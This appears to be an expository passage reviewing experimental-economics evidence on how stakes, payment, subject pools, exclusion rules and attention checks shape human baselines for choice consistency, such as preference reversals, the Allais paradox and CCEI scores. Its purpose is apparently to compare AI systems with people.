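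Rewarding people for the selling prices they state is harder than rewarding them for their choices, because a seller normally has a reason to ask for too much. Experimenters usually solve this by drawing a random offer and buying the gamble at that offer if it is at least as high as the stated price. Someone who asks for more than the gamble is worth to them may miss a good sale, and someone who asks for less may have to accept a bad one. The best strategy is therefore to state the true value, and economists call such payments truth-revealing.

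Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, reanalyzed the published experiments with this distinction in mind. The overall reversal rate was 41 percent in 4,644 comparisons without payment and 36 percent in 3,185 with truth-revealing payment, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.089). But payment did change the pattern of answers, and they argue that random error can explain the paid pattern but not the unpaid one.

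Their argument uses a simple model of noise. Suppose that a share q of people really prefer the safer gamble, and that people make mistakes at a rate r when choosing and s when pricing. Then

- share who pick the safer gamble = q + r(1 − 2q)
- share who price the safer gamble higher = q + s(1 − 2q)

Mistakes move both shares from q towards one half, but neither share can cross one half as long as people are right more often than wrong. In the pooled unpaid data, 52 percent of choices favored the safer gamble but only 32 percent of prices did, so stable preferences with random errors cannot produce both shares. With truth-revealing payment, the shares were 41 and 28 percent, which the model can reproduce.

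In the model, noise can also produce lopsided reversals if people make more mistakes in one task than in the other. Fitted to the data from the paid condition of Grether and Plott's experiment, the model implies that 12 percent of people preferred the safer gamble, and that people made mistakes 32 percent of the time when choosing and 8 percent of the time when pricing. On these figures, about three-quarters of the people who chose the safer gamble did so by mistake, and those who then "reversed" by putting a higher price on the other gamble were showing their actual preference.

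It is possible, though odd, that people make four times as many mistakes when choosing between two gambles as when pricing them. Berg and colleagues' model has three adjustable numbers and the paid data contain only three independent proportions, so the model fits perfectly whenever a valid solution exists. Their point that it fits the data as well as any model could is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The reanalysis shows that payment brings choices and prices closer together, but not that the remaining reversals are all noise. Simply counting reversals gives a similar human baseline with or without payment.

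The 2013 experiments separate the effect of being paid from the effect of seeing how gambles turn out. The two normally go together because an experimenter has to play a gamble to pay it out. When nobody played the gambles, 67 percent of choices and 40 percent of prices favored the safer gamble. When the experimenters played them but still paid only a flat fee, the shares were 60 and 50 percent, close enough to be consistent with the noise model. Berg and colleagues suggest that people use the outcomes to keep score. The evidence is weak, though, because each condition had fewer than 150 comparisons, with up to six from each person, and the reversal rate fell only from 41 to 39 percent.

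Reversals did become much rarer when people had a strong reason to prefer one gamble. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers converted points into chances of winning a prize on a scale that rewarded caution. About nine in ten choices favored the safer gamble, and only 16 percent of comparisons were reversals. So part of the usual 40 percent reversal rate probably comes from the design, which pairs gambles of nearly equal value.

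Pricing gambles in money seems to introduce an additional distortion. The 2015 paper *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* reports fewer reversals when people valued gambles in probabilities of winning instead of sums of money. A model of random choice could account for the remaining reversals.

### A month's income for a right answer

Payments in reversal experiments were still modest. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised the stakes much further by running their experiment in Nairobi, where $130 was more than the typical participant's monthly income. Their 1,236 university students each answered two questions about one bias for a flat fee, then two about a different bias for a possible bonus of either $1.30, an ordinary laboratory payment, or $130. The researchers picked one of the two bonus questions at random and paid the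 bonus if the student had answered it correctly.

The questions covered four biases:

- **Intuitive answers.** The Cognitive Reflection Test asks questions whose obvious answer is wrong. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.
- **Base-rate neglect.** One percent of women have a disease, a test detects 80 percent of cases, and it also comes back positive for 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8 percent chance of having the disease, and people usually guess far higher.
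- **Contingent reasoning.** Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. To check the rule that every even card is green on the other side, one must turn over the 8 and the brown card. Many people turn over the green one.
- **Anchoring.** Students estimated unknown quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, much as in the anchoring experiment that Fitzgerald reanalyzed.

The researchers used an abstract and a more intuitive version of both the base-rate problem and the card problem, bringing the total to six tasks. The intuitive card problem asks whose age or drink to check in a bar.

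Students worked harder for the large bonus, taking 39 percent longer on average than students who could earn the small one. The increase ranged from 24 percent in anchoring to 52 percent in the intuitive base-rate problem. The extra time improved accuracy very little. The figures below come from the paper's regression estimates, and the last column gives the largest improvement within the 95 percent confidence intervals.

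| Task | Right answers for $1.30 | Right answers for $130 | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Cards, intuitive | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. In the anchoring task, each additional point in the irrelevant number moved estimates by about half a point at both stake levels. Even with a month's income on offer, error rates ranged from about 40 to 90 percent.

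The researchers also asked 68 people to forecast the results, 45 of them researchers and the rest Harvard students who had studied experimental economics. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by 25 percent from no bonus to the small one, and by another 25 percent from the small bonus to the large one. They correctly predicted that the biases would persist, but overestimated how much the bonuses would improve performance.

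Enke and colleagues think that effort helps people override a hasty answer but doesn't give them a method they lack. People can easily check the bat-and-ball answer once they doubt it, but to solve the disease problem they need to know how to use the base rate. The study's other data fit this explanation. An extra minute on a problem was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy, and students who could earn the large bonus were hardly more confident in their answers.

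The $1.30 and $130 bonuses were randomly assigned, but the flat-fee questions always came first, so students had had some practice by the time they could earn a bonus. Response times were nearly identical with no bonus and with the small one. Accuracy across the five tasks in the table was about 3 points lower without a bonus, but practice could account for that gap.

These tasks all have right answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preference consistency. They suggest that large stakes would remove some contradictions caused by hasty reading, but would do less to reduce those caused by how a person approaches the problem. When people choose between gambles, though, larger stakes may also change their preferences.

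### Stakes and caution

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested this with their ten-row lottery list. At the lowest stakes, the safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60 and the risky one $3.85 or $0.10. They then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90. At the highest stakes, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. The table shows the average number of safe choices out of ten among people who faced the large prizes both hypothetically and for real.

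| Size of large prizes | People | Small real prizes | Large hypothetical prizes | Large real prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious when large prizes were real, but not when they were imaginary. At the highest stakes, six of the 18 participants refused any chance of the $9 prize and took the risky lottery only in the last row, where it was certain to pay $346.50. When the small prizes returned at the end, people made roughly the same choices as they had at first.

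Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment on Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected that the large real prizes always followed the small ones, so the order could have caused part of the rise in caution. Holt and Laury replied the same year with new data that avoided this problem, and caution still rose with real prizes.

Someone who takes a risk for $3.85 but not for $346.50 isn't contradicting themselves. Holt and Laury fitted all of the real choices with one utility function plus some noise:

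U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx^(1−r))) / α

With their estimates of α = 0.029 and r = 0.269, relative risk aversion rises from about 0.3 at $2 to about 1.2 at $180. This standard measure of caution is zero for someone who cares only about average payoffs. The utility function is the same at all stakes, so a person who followed it without error would choose differently at different stakes and still pass every test of consistency.

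### The Allais paradox

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a problem in which he expected large stakes to cause violations. It consists of two choices, in which X is a sum of money.

| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Sure-thing pair | X for certain | 10% chance of 5X, 89% chance of X, 1% chance of nothing |
| Long-shot pair | 11% chance of X, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 5X, otherwise nothing |

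Many people take the safe option in the sure-thing pair and the risky option in the long-shot pair. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, rules this out. Set the utility of nothing at 0. In the sure-thing pair, the safe option is better if

u(X) > 0.10·u(5X) + 0.89·u(X)

Subtracting 0.89·u(X) from both sides leaves 0.11·u(X) > 0.10·u(5X), which is also the condition for preferring the safe option in the long-shot pair. Someone who follows the theory must therefore choose the safe option in both pairs or the risky option in both, whatever their attitude to risk. People who choose one of each break the independence axiom, which requires them to ignore anything two options share, in this case an 89 percent chance of X.

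The Allais pattern is a milder kind of inconsistency than a preference reversal. A person who gives extra weight to certainty can have one stable ranking of all four options, choose according to it every time, and still show the pattern. An AI system that did this would violate expected utility theory without contradicting itself, so a study should report Allais patterns and preference reversals separately.

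Allais set X at 100 million old francs, about $3.25 million today, because he thought people would prefer certainty when the sum was large relative to their wealth. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, tested his idea with 955 students in Nairobi. X was 100 shillings (about $0.80) at low stakes and 10,000 shillings (about $80) at high stakes, where the top prize was about $400, or four to five months of a typical participant's income.

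Students with hypothetical prizes answered both questions, but each student who played for real money faced only one of the two pairs. The usual method of asking several questions and paying for one at random would have spoiled this experiment, since a "certain" prize is no longer certain if the question may not count. The researchers therefore couldn't identify individual violators in the paid groups, so they measured how much more often people chose the safe option in the sure-thing pair than in the long-shot pair. If everyone followed expected utility, this gap would be roughly zero, because students were assigned to the pairs at random.

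| Stakes | Safe choice, sure-thing pair | Safe choice, long-shot pair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, real | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| High, real | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| Low, hypothetical | 28% | 11% | 17 points |
| High, hypothetical | 48% | 17% | 31 points |

Multiplying the real prizes by 100 raised the gap from 10 to 24 percentage points (p = 0.024). Students took longer over the high-stakes choices, so less careful thought is unlikely to explain the increase. Noise is also unlikely to explain it. The difference in utility between the safe and risky options is the same in both pairs, so equally large random errors would push both shares towards one half without creating a gap. At the high stakes, such errors would pull the 56 percent share down and the 32 percent share up, shrinking the gap.

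The size of the increase depends on the scale used to measure it. The odds of a safe choice were 3.2 times as high in the sure-thing pair as in the long-shot pair at low stakes, and 2.7 times as high at high stakes, so by this measure the effect of certainty didn't grow. When nearly everyone takes the gamble, as they did for small prizes, few people are close enough to switching for certainty to change their choice. Greater caution at high stakes may simply have brought more people close to switching.

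Gneezy and colleagues show that well-known alternatives to expected utility allow for this. In one of them, people distort probabilities. For example, they might treat the 1 percent chance of nothing as if it were 9 percent, a 10 percent chance as if it were 18 percent and an 11 percent chance as if it were 19 percent. They would then show the Allais pattern whenever the prize 5X is worth between 1.06 and 1.5 times as much to them as X. Few people would value 500 shillings at less than 1.5 times 100 shillings. More might do so with 50,000 and 10,000, if the smaller prize already solved their most pressing problems. The Allais pattern could therefore become more common at higher stakes even if people distorted probabilities by the same amount. The experiment is strong evidence that large stakes don't remove the Allais pattern, but weaker evidence that they strengthen the bias behind it.

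### Real pennies or imaginary fortunes

Few laboratories can offer months of income, so the Nairobi researchers also tested which cheaper method comes closest to real high stakes. Large imaginary prizes came closer than small real ones. In the sure-thing pair, 56 percent chose the safe option for large real prizes, 48 percent for large imaginary prizes and 15 percent for small real prizes. Average decision times were 184, 176 and 155 seconds, respectively.

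The advantage is less certain for violations. The gap with large imaginary prizes was 7 points away from the real high-stakes gap, and the gap with small real prizes was 14 points away, but those two distances didn't differ significantly (p = 0.53). Paid students answered only one question, so a fairer comparison uses only the first question that each student answered. It gives gaps of 23.9 points for large imaginary prizes and 24.1 for real ones.

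People still underestimated how cautious they would be when the prizes were imaginary. In the long-shot pair, 17 percent chose safely when the large prizes were imaginary and 32 percent when they were real. Holt and Laury's participants underestimated their caution too, but raising the imaginary prizes had almost no effect on their choices. In Nairobi, it raised safe choices in the sure-thing pair from 28 to 48 percent. The Nairobi prizes grew by a larger factor and were much larger relative to income, which may have made them easier to take seriously. Holt and Laury's participants had also just played for real money and then signed a statement that they would not receive the large hypothetical prizes.

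The result of comparing an AI system with people can depend on which human condition is the baseline. A system with a 15-point gap on these questions would look more prone to the Allais pattern than people playing for 80 cents, but less prone than people playing for $80, whether real or imaginary.

### Earlier experiments and the problem of noise

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the Allais pattern a "fragile empirical finding". The pattern tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter states each lottery's probabilities directly instead of describing it in stages. Some designs tend to produce the opposite pattern.

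Pooled data can't separate the effect of large stakes from the effect of hypothetical ones, because the experiments that paid real money used small amounts. The Nairobi results suggest that size matters more, since the gap was wide at high stakes with or without payment. Hypothetical stakes may also contribute, because the gap was about 7 points wider without payment at both stake levels, though this difference was not significant at high stakes.

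Allais also described a related violation called the common-ratio effect. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's version, people choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of 4,000, and most take the sure amount. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a 25 percent chance of 3,000 or a 20 percent chance of 4,000, and most people now prefer the chance at the larger prize. Expected utility theory requires the same preference in both choices. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reanalyzed 14,909 observations from 143 designs and found that this effect also depends on the design. It is more likely when the probabilities are divided by a large number and when the smaller prize is close to the larger one.

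Noise matters more here than in the Allais problem, because dividing the probabilities by four also divides the utility difference by four. In the logit model, a person who takes the sure amount 80 percent of the time would take the safer option 59 percent of the time in the scaled-down pair. A researcher who saw only that drop could mistake it for a systematic violation, although the person's preference hasn't changed.

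In 2024, Christina McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking for valuations instead of choices, and found no systematic common-ratio effect. The stakes were low, averaging $1.51 in choice-based pay per participant, according to Gneezy and colleagues. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue that valuation tests are biased even when people follow expected utility, and propose a stricter choice-based test that stays unbiased under common models of noise. When they applied it to existing data, the common-ratio effect was still highly prevalent. Noise therefore inflates some older estimates, but it probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

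### Markets and repetition

Economists also object that laboratory results are weak evidence about markets, where inconsistent people lose money. Suppose someone values a risky gamble at $15 and a safer one at $12, but prefers the safer one. A trader can sell them the risky gamble for $15, swap it for the safer one, buy that back for $12 and keep $3. After a few rounds, the person ought to notice. On this view, people learn to be consistent when the sums are large and the losses are repeated.

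The Nairobi experiments suggest that large sums alone don't remove systematic violations. Their results are consistent with Camerer and Hogarth's 1999 review, which, as quoted by Enke and colleagues, found that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives". But the students in Nairobi answered each question once and had no chance to learn from losses, so the experiments don't test whether repetition reduces violations. Trading experience may also reduce them, though that depends more on who is choosing than on the amount at stake.

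Repetition seems to reduce noise. When Holt and Laury first gave 212 people the list with small prizes, 28 switched back to the safe lottery after choosing the risky one. When they repeated the list at the end with the same prizes, 14 did, so the rate fell from 13 to 7 percent. The rate was about 5.5 percent with real prizes 50 or 90 times as large, but that was only two people out of 37. With large hypothetical prizes, it was between 8 and 10 percent. Practice and payment are hard to separate in these figures because most people saw the list several times.

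Evidence on whether repetition removes systematic violations is mixed. *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) examines preference reversals in markets and individual decisions. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, reversals became about equally common in both directions, as they would if the bias had gone and only noise remained. This is the best support for the market argument, and it depends on learning as well as payment.

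*The Persistence of Common-Ratio Effects in Multiple-Play Decisions* combines new and earlier studies and finds that the common-ratio effect shrinks but does not disappear when a gamble is played many times. People make a single decision about the whole series, so they get no practice, but the average payoff becomes a better guide to what they will receive. In six studies that gave the same people both versions of the choice, the common-ratio pattern almost always remained the most frequent one. Neither prompts to think about the long run nor participants' skill with numbers made a significant difference.

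## Students, the general population and who is left out

Who takes part in a study can matter more than whether the researchers pay them. In the experiment by Hackethal and colleagues, payment had no detectable effect on multiple switching, but private investors did it about three times as often as students. A human baseline can also change within one subject pool, even if no one chooses differently, because some people ignore the invitation, others quit halfway, and researchers often remove some of those who finish.

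### From invitation to final sample

The Dutch study by Choi and colleagues describes the people who didn't take part as well as those who did. The researchers recruited at random from CentERpanel, a weekly online survey of more than 2,000 households designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. Of the 2,340 people they invited, 968 never logged in, 190 logged in but quit, and 1,182 finished all 25 budget choices. The average CCEI of 0.881 comes from this last group, about half of those invited. The table breaks down the people invited by age, using counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

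| Age | Invited | Never logged in | Logged in but quit | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–34 | 478 | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| 35–49 | 643 | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| 50–64 | 761 | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| 65 and over | 458 | 30% | 19% | 51% |

Young people often ignored the invitation, but almost all of those who logged in finished. Older people were more likely to log in but much more likely to give up. These differences nearly cancelled out, so people aged 65 and over made up about 20 percent both of those invited and of those who finished. The final sample therefore looks representative by age, but its older members may not be typical of their age group. If some older people quit because the task confused them, they would probably have scored low, which would make the study's average of 0.843 for that age group too high.

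By a rough calculation, if all 190 people who quit had scored 0.659, the average for simulated random choosers on these budgets, the average for everyone who logged in would have been 0.850 instead of 0.881. The people who never logged in are harder to allow for, because they hadn't seen the task and so can't have been put off by it.

Choi and colleagues checked for selection bias using James Heckman's 1979 method, which models participation and consistency scores together. It requires a variable that affects participation but is not otherwise related to consistency. They used the share of survey invitations that each person had completed in the previous three months. The corrected estimates were virtually identical to the uncorrected ones.

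This result depends on an assumption that may not hold, because people who answer nearly every survey may be unusually diligent, and diligent people may choose more carefully. The supermarket study by Chen and colleagues provides some evidence against this concern, since a short personality measure of conscientiousness did not predict how consistently people chose in the experiment.

### Age, education, income and sex

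The online appendix by Choi and colleagues gives the spread of scores within each group as well as the average.

| Group | Average CCEI | One in ten scored below | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 16–34 | 0.920 | 0.734 | 0.979 |
| Age 65 and over | 0.843 | 0.595 | 0.882 |
| High education | 0.899 | 0.686 | 0.963 |
| Low education | 0.863 | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Household income of €5,000 or more a month | 0.901 | 0.729 | 0.968 |
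| Household income under €2,500 a month | 0.856 | 0.617 | 0.911 |
| Women | 0.874 | 0.666 | 0.928 |
| Everyone | 0.881 | 0.676 | 0.930 |

These groups overlap, since older people are more likely to have left school early and to live on a pension. The authors therefore estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. People aged 65 and over scored 5.1 points lower than people under 35, where one point is 0.01 on the CCEI. The lowest income group scored 3.3 points below the highest, people with low education scored 2.6 points below people with high education, and women scored 2.4 points below men.

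These characteristics, together with occupation and household composition, explain only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. At least a quarter of people under 35 scored a perfect 1, while a tenth of them scored below 0.734. At least a tenth of people aged 65 and over also scored 1. An AI system could therefore score above the average for every group in the table and still be less consistent than many people in each group.

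The gaps change on the stricter test, which lowered the Dutch average to 0.733 by also penalizing people for buying too much of the more expensive account. The education gap grows to 6.0 points, and the gap for people aged 65 and over grows to 8.1. The gap between women and men shrinks to 1.1 points and the income gap to 1.7, and neither is statistically significant. So it is fairly safe to say that younger and more educated people did better in this study, but the differences by sex and income depend on how the researchers score the choices.

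### Why the Berkeley group scored higher

The Berkeley students and staff averaged 0.954, and about 65 percent of them scored above 0.95, compared with 45 percent of the Dutch sample. Chen and colleagues give the Berkeley average as 0.937, which would reduce the gap between the two studies from 7.3 points to 5.6. The studies also differed in several other ways, so the gap alone doesn't establish that students choose more consistently than the general population.

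Age could explain a good part of the 7.3-point gap. Dutch participants under 35 averaged 0.920, 3.4 points below the Berkeley group, so restricting the comparison to them removes just over half of the gap.

The number of decisions has the opposite effect. Adding choices to a set can lower its CCEI but never raise it, because every existing contradiction remains. Chen and colleagues' participants averaged 0.967 on the first 11 budgets and 0.981 on the last 11, but only 0.941 on all 22 together. The Berkeley participants made twice as many choices as the Dutch, so the gap might have been wider if both groups had made the same number. However, the higher score on the last 11 budgets suggests that people improve with practice, and the Berkeley group had more practice.

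The settings also differed, since the Berkeley participants came to a laboratory while the Dutch took part online, where a phone call or a child could interrupt them. The Berkeley group had chosen to join an economics experiment, whereas researchers approached the Dutch participants at random from an existing panel. The participants also came from different countries and earned different amounts, although the experiments on ordinary payment suggest that the amounts mattered little.

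Chen and colleagues tested a third group, supermarket customers in southern China. About 45 percent had not completed high school, and 80 percent were women. They still averaged 0.941 on the CCEI, close to the Berkeley score. The test was not especially easy to pass, since random choosers averaged 0.635 on the same budgets. But the customers took part in person at nearby supermarkets, and they chose from 11 points on each budget line instead of anywhere along it, which the researchers did to make the task easier to understand. Within this group, education made no significant difference to the CCEI.

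The Chinese customers scored almost as well as the Berkeley group, so people don't need to be students to do so. The customers were also a selected group, since the researchers started from 6,144 frequent shoppers, had contact details for about half, and recruited 1,055. Still, the customers' scores suggest that the format and setting account for some of the gap between the Dutch and Berkeley scores.

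The Dutch participants were also more cautious on average than the Berkeley group, but that is a difference in preferences, not in consistency.

### Students, online workers and other countries

Subject pools are easier to compare when they all answer the same questions. In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) gave one large paid survey to almost all the undergraduates at a university, a representative sample of the US population, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. The non-student samples gave noisier answers. The students were otherwise a reasonable guide to the other groups, since their behavior offered bounds on the others' behavior and the correlations between different behaviors were similar in all three samples.

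Students' choices are less noisy than other people's, which helps most economists because it makes relationships between behaviors easier to see. But a consistency baseline partly measures noise, so using students as the human baseline for an AI system will probably make people in general look more consistent than they are.

Snowberg and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments and found no evidence that being observed changed behavior. This makes it less likely that the Berkeley group scored higher because experimenters were watching, though a laboratory could still help by removing distractions.

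Online workers are also unrepresentative of the population. In Snowberg and Yariv's appendix, people aged 65 and over make up 13 percent of the representative sample but 1 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers. Retired people make up 18 percent of the representative sample and 2 percent of the workers. The workers are poorer too, with 32 percent earning less than $20,000, compared with 17 percent of the representative sample.

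The absence of older people probably matters little. If the Dutch study had left out everyone aged 65 and over, its average would have risen only from 0.881 to 0.890. Few of the workers were old, yet they gave noisier answers than the students, so age can't be the main reason for the difference.

Students also differ from country to country. *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites* (Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues, 2023) compared elite students in the United States and Africa on paid choices between risky options. The African students attended the University of Dar es Salaam in Tanzania, according to an earlier version, *Is There a Development Gap in Rationality?* (Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues, 2014). A utility function could generally account for most students' choices in both groups, but the Americans scored substantially higher on economic rationality.

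The gap in consistency between the two groups was much smaller than their gap on a standard test of cognitive ability. The students earned money for the risky choices but not for the cognitive test, so motivation may explain part of the difference between the two gaps. A gap in unpaid test scores is therefore a poor guide to how much two subject pools will differ in consistency.

### Whether schooling makes people more consistent

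The Dutch education gap may exist because schooling teaches people to make more consistent choices, or because people who already choose consistently stay in school longer. An experiment in Malawi, which Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues published in 2018, helps to separate these explanations because help with schooling was assigned at random.

In 2012, the researchers randomly selected classrooms of girls at 33 public secondary schools. For one year, they paid the girls' school fees and gave them a small cash stipend, worth about $70 per student in total, on condition that the girls stayed in school. The main sample was 2,812 girls who were in ninth or tenth grade at the start, according to *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials. Four years later, the researchers gave them tasks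 in which they divided money between risky options or between earlier and later dates. The study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economics trials, lists planned measures including GARP violations and the CCEI.

Girls who had received support in ninth grade scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the comparison group on the risk task and 3.1 points higher on the task about dates. The support had no detectable effect on girls who had received it in tenth grade.

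The support also included money, which could have affected the girls' choices in other ways, but the education results fit the idea that schooling was responsible. Among the ninth graders, support lowered the dropout rate by 8.3 percentage points and raised the share who passed a national exam by 14.1 percentage points. The tenth graders received the same kind of support, and the researchers found no effect on their education or their decisions. However, a clear effect in one grade and none in another doesn't prove that the two grades responded differently. It is also unclear which part of schooling mattered, because the program did not change total years of schooling across the whole sample.

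J-PAL reports that changes in preferences, cognitive ability and personality explain only about a third of the improvement. The effect is roughly as large as the education gap in the Dutch study, although the tasks and populations were very different. Education therefore seems to cause at least part of the gap between more and less educated people, so researchers can't attribute it all to who agreed to take part.

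### Wealth and supermarket purchases

A low CCEI score might mean only that someone is bad at moving a pointer along a line on a screen. To test whether the score reflects something broader, Choi and colleagues compared it with household wealth. CentERpanel asks each household who handles its finances, and the main analysis covered 517 households in which that person was at least 35 and had completed the experiment.

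Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, a CCEI score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18 percent more wealth. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 3 to 33 percent. It hardly changed when the researchers accounted for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live. Households with higher scores were also more likely to own their homes, which has large tax advantages in the Netherlands. These results suggest that the CCEI measures more than how well people use the experiment's computer interface, but they don't show that consistent choices made people wealthy.

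The CCEI does not seem to measure a general trait, however. Some of the panel members had also taken part in an earlier lottery-list experiment by Hans-Martin von Gaudecker and colleagues, who estimated how often each person answered at random. Among the 624 people who completed both experiments, that estimate's correlation with the CCEI was only 0.178, so people who look inconsistent on budget choices often don't look inconsistent on lottery lists. The CCEI's correlation with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, was 0.193.

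The supermarket study compared customers' choices in an experiment with their everyday purchases. Chen and colleagues treated each month's spending as one budget and found almost no correlation (−0.011) between customers' scores in the two settings.

Customers' supermarket purchases were much closer to random than their choices in the experiment, even though their average consistency scores were similar, at 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment. Random choosers would have averaged 0.847 on the supermarket budgets and only 0.635 on the experimental ones. The researchers confirmed the difference by shuffling each person's spending shares across budgets. A person passed this test if their real choices scored higher than at least 95 percent of the shuffled ones. About 77 percent of customers passed in the experiment, but only 23 percent passed in the supermarket. Those who passed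 in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket.

Some of these apparent contradictions may be changes in taste. Customers' preferences in spring differed from those in fall and winter, and a person who wants more vegetables in spring can violate GARP over a year without making a mistake. The researchers also had to construct the budgets from monthly spending and average prices, whereas participants in the experiment saw each budget on a screen.

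A noisy measure can't correlate strongly with anything, so the near-zero result needs some care. As a rough rule,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability here means how well a measure correlates with itself when repeated. Among 938 supermarket customers with four years of data, scores from different pairs of years correlated at 0.11 to 0.19. If we take the supermarket measure's reliability as 0.15 and assume 0.5 for the experiment, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.27. With 1,055 people, the margin of error is about 0.06 either way, so the data are hard to reconcile with a true correlation above about 0.2. Measurement error therefore makes the result less striking but probably doesn't fully account for it.

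Consistency was much more strongly correlated between experimental tasks. In a second experiment with 302 customers, consistency on risky choices correlated at 0.41 with consistency on choices about sharing money and at 0.31 with consistency on choices between ham and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues also calculated a correlation of 0.51 between consistency on the risk and time tasks in the Malawi data.

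### How exclusions raise a baseline

Researchers often remove participants whose answers look careless. This can help them estimate a preference, because careless answers add noise to the estimate. But when they are measuring consistency, removing people for inconsistency discards part of what they are trying to measure.

Choi and colleagues kept inconsistent participants in their Dutch sample of 1,182, and their appendix reports how many scored in each range. We can use those figures to estimate how far stricter exclusion rules would have moved the average.

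| Who is removed | Share of sample removed | Average CCEI of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0.881 |
| Everyone below 0.65 | 8% | about 0.909 |
| Everyone below 0.80 | 24% | about 0.945 |
| Everyone below 0.95 | 55% | about 0.988 |

A cutoff of 0.65 raises the baseline by almost 3 points, which is more than the gap between Dutch participants with high and low education. This cutoff may seem reasonable because it is close to the average score for random choosers. A cutoff of 0.80 makes the Dutch sample look nearly as consistent as the Berkeley group. An AI system that scored 0.93 would be above the human baseline under the first two rules in the table and below it under the other two.

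The same problem is more extreme with lottery lists. A person who switches several times has no single switching row, so researchers who want to measure risk taking often drop them, as Hackethal and colleagues did. Everyone who remains is then consistent by definition. The number of people dropped is the human baseline for multiple switching, and readers who look only at the final sample will miss it.

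The share of people who switch back and forth ranges from about 7 percent among the Innsbruck students to 23 percent among the German private investors. In *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list*, Yu, Zhang and Zuo also describe the share who do this as substantial, and they found that a nudge reduced it.

Instructions can change the rate of multiple switching even within one subject pool. Bruner (2011) read students a short script before the written instructions, stressing that only one decision would determine their earnings. Multiple switching fell from 13.3 to 2.3 percent in one list format and from 25.8 to 6.7 percent in another. The samples were small. An earlier version, Bruner (2008), reports 31 students in the control sessions and 45 in the others, so the larger drop was from eight people to three. Even so, the result suggests that many multiple switchers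 misunderstood the task. If so, a human baseline depends partly on how well the experimenter explained the task.

Excluding people can also make a sample's preferences appear to change. Suppose that 80 people answer a ten-row list consistently and average six safe choices, while another 20 flip a coin for each row and average five. Excluding the coin flippers raises the overall average from 5.8 safe choices to 6.0, so the sample looks more cautious even though nobody's attitude to risk has changed.

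Exclusion rules can also change the makeup of a sample. If Hackethal and colleagues had removed multiple switchers from their whole study, they would have lost about 190 of their 821 private investors but only about 30 of their 415 students. Investors would have fallen from 55 to 51 percent of the sample, and the remaining investors would have been the ones who behaved most like students.

### Attention checks and answers written by AI

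An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer correctly, such as an instruction to select "strongly disagree" on a particular line. Researchers drop participants who fail. This is a better way to remove careless participants than dropping those with low consistency scores, which guarantees that the people who remain are consistent. Attention checks still tend to raise the baseline, since people who skip instructions are likely to make noisier choices.

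Suppose that a tenth of the participants in a budget experiment click at random and average 0.659, while the rest average 0.906. The overall average is then 0.881, the same as in the Dutch study. A check with five possible answers would catch four-fifths of the random clickers, and the others would pass by luck. Excluding those who failed would raise the average to about 0.901. A second independent check would catch most of the remaining random clickers. Whether 0.88 or 0.90 is the better human baseline depends on whether the researcher wants to count carelessness as part of how people choose. Either figure is defensible if the study reports how many people failed and how they scored.

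Attention checks offer less protection when a participant has an AI system answer the questions. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize text, and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of them used a language model. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took online surveys and passed 99.8 percent of attention checks. Neither study measured how often people use AI to answer lottery lists or budget tasks. Clicking through a list takes little effort, so participants may have less reason to use AI for it than for writing, but someone who wants to complete many surveys for money can let an agent do all of them.

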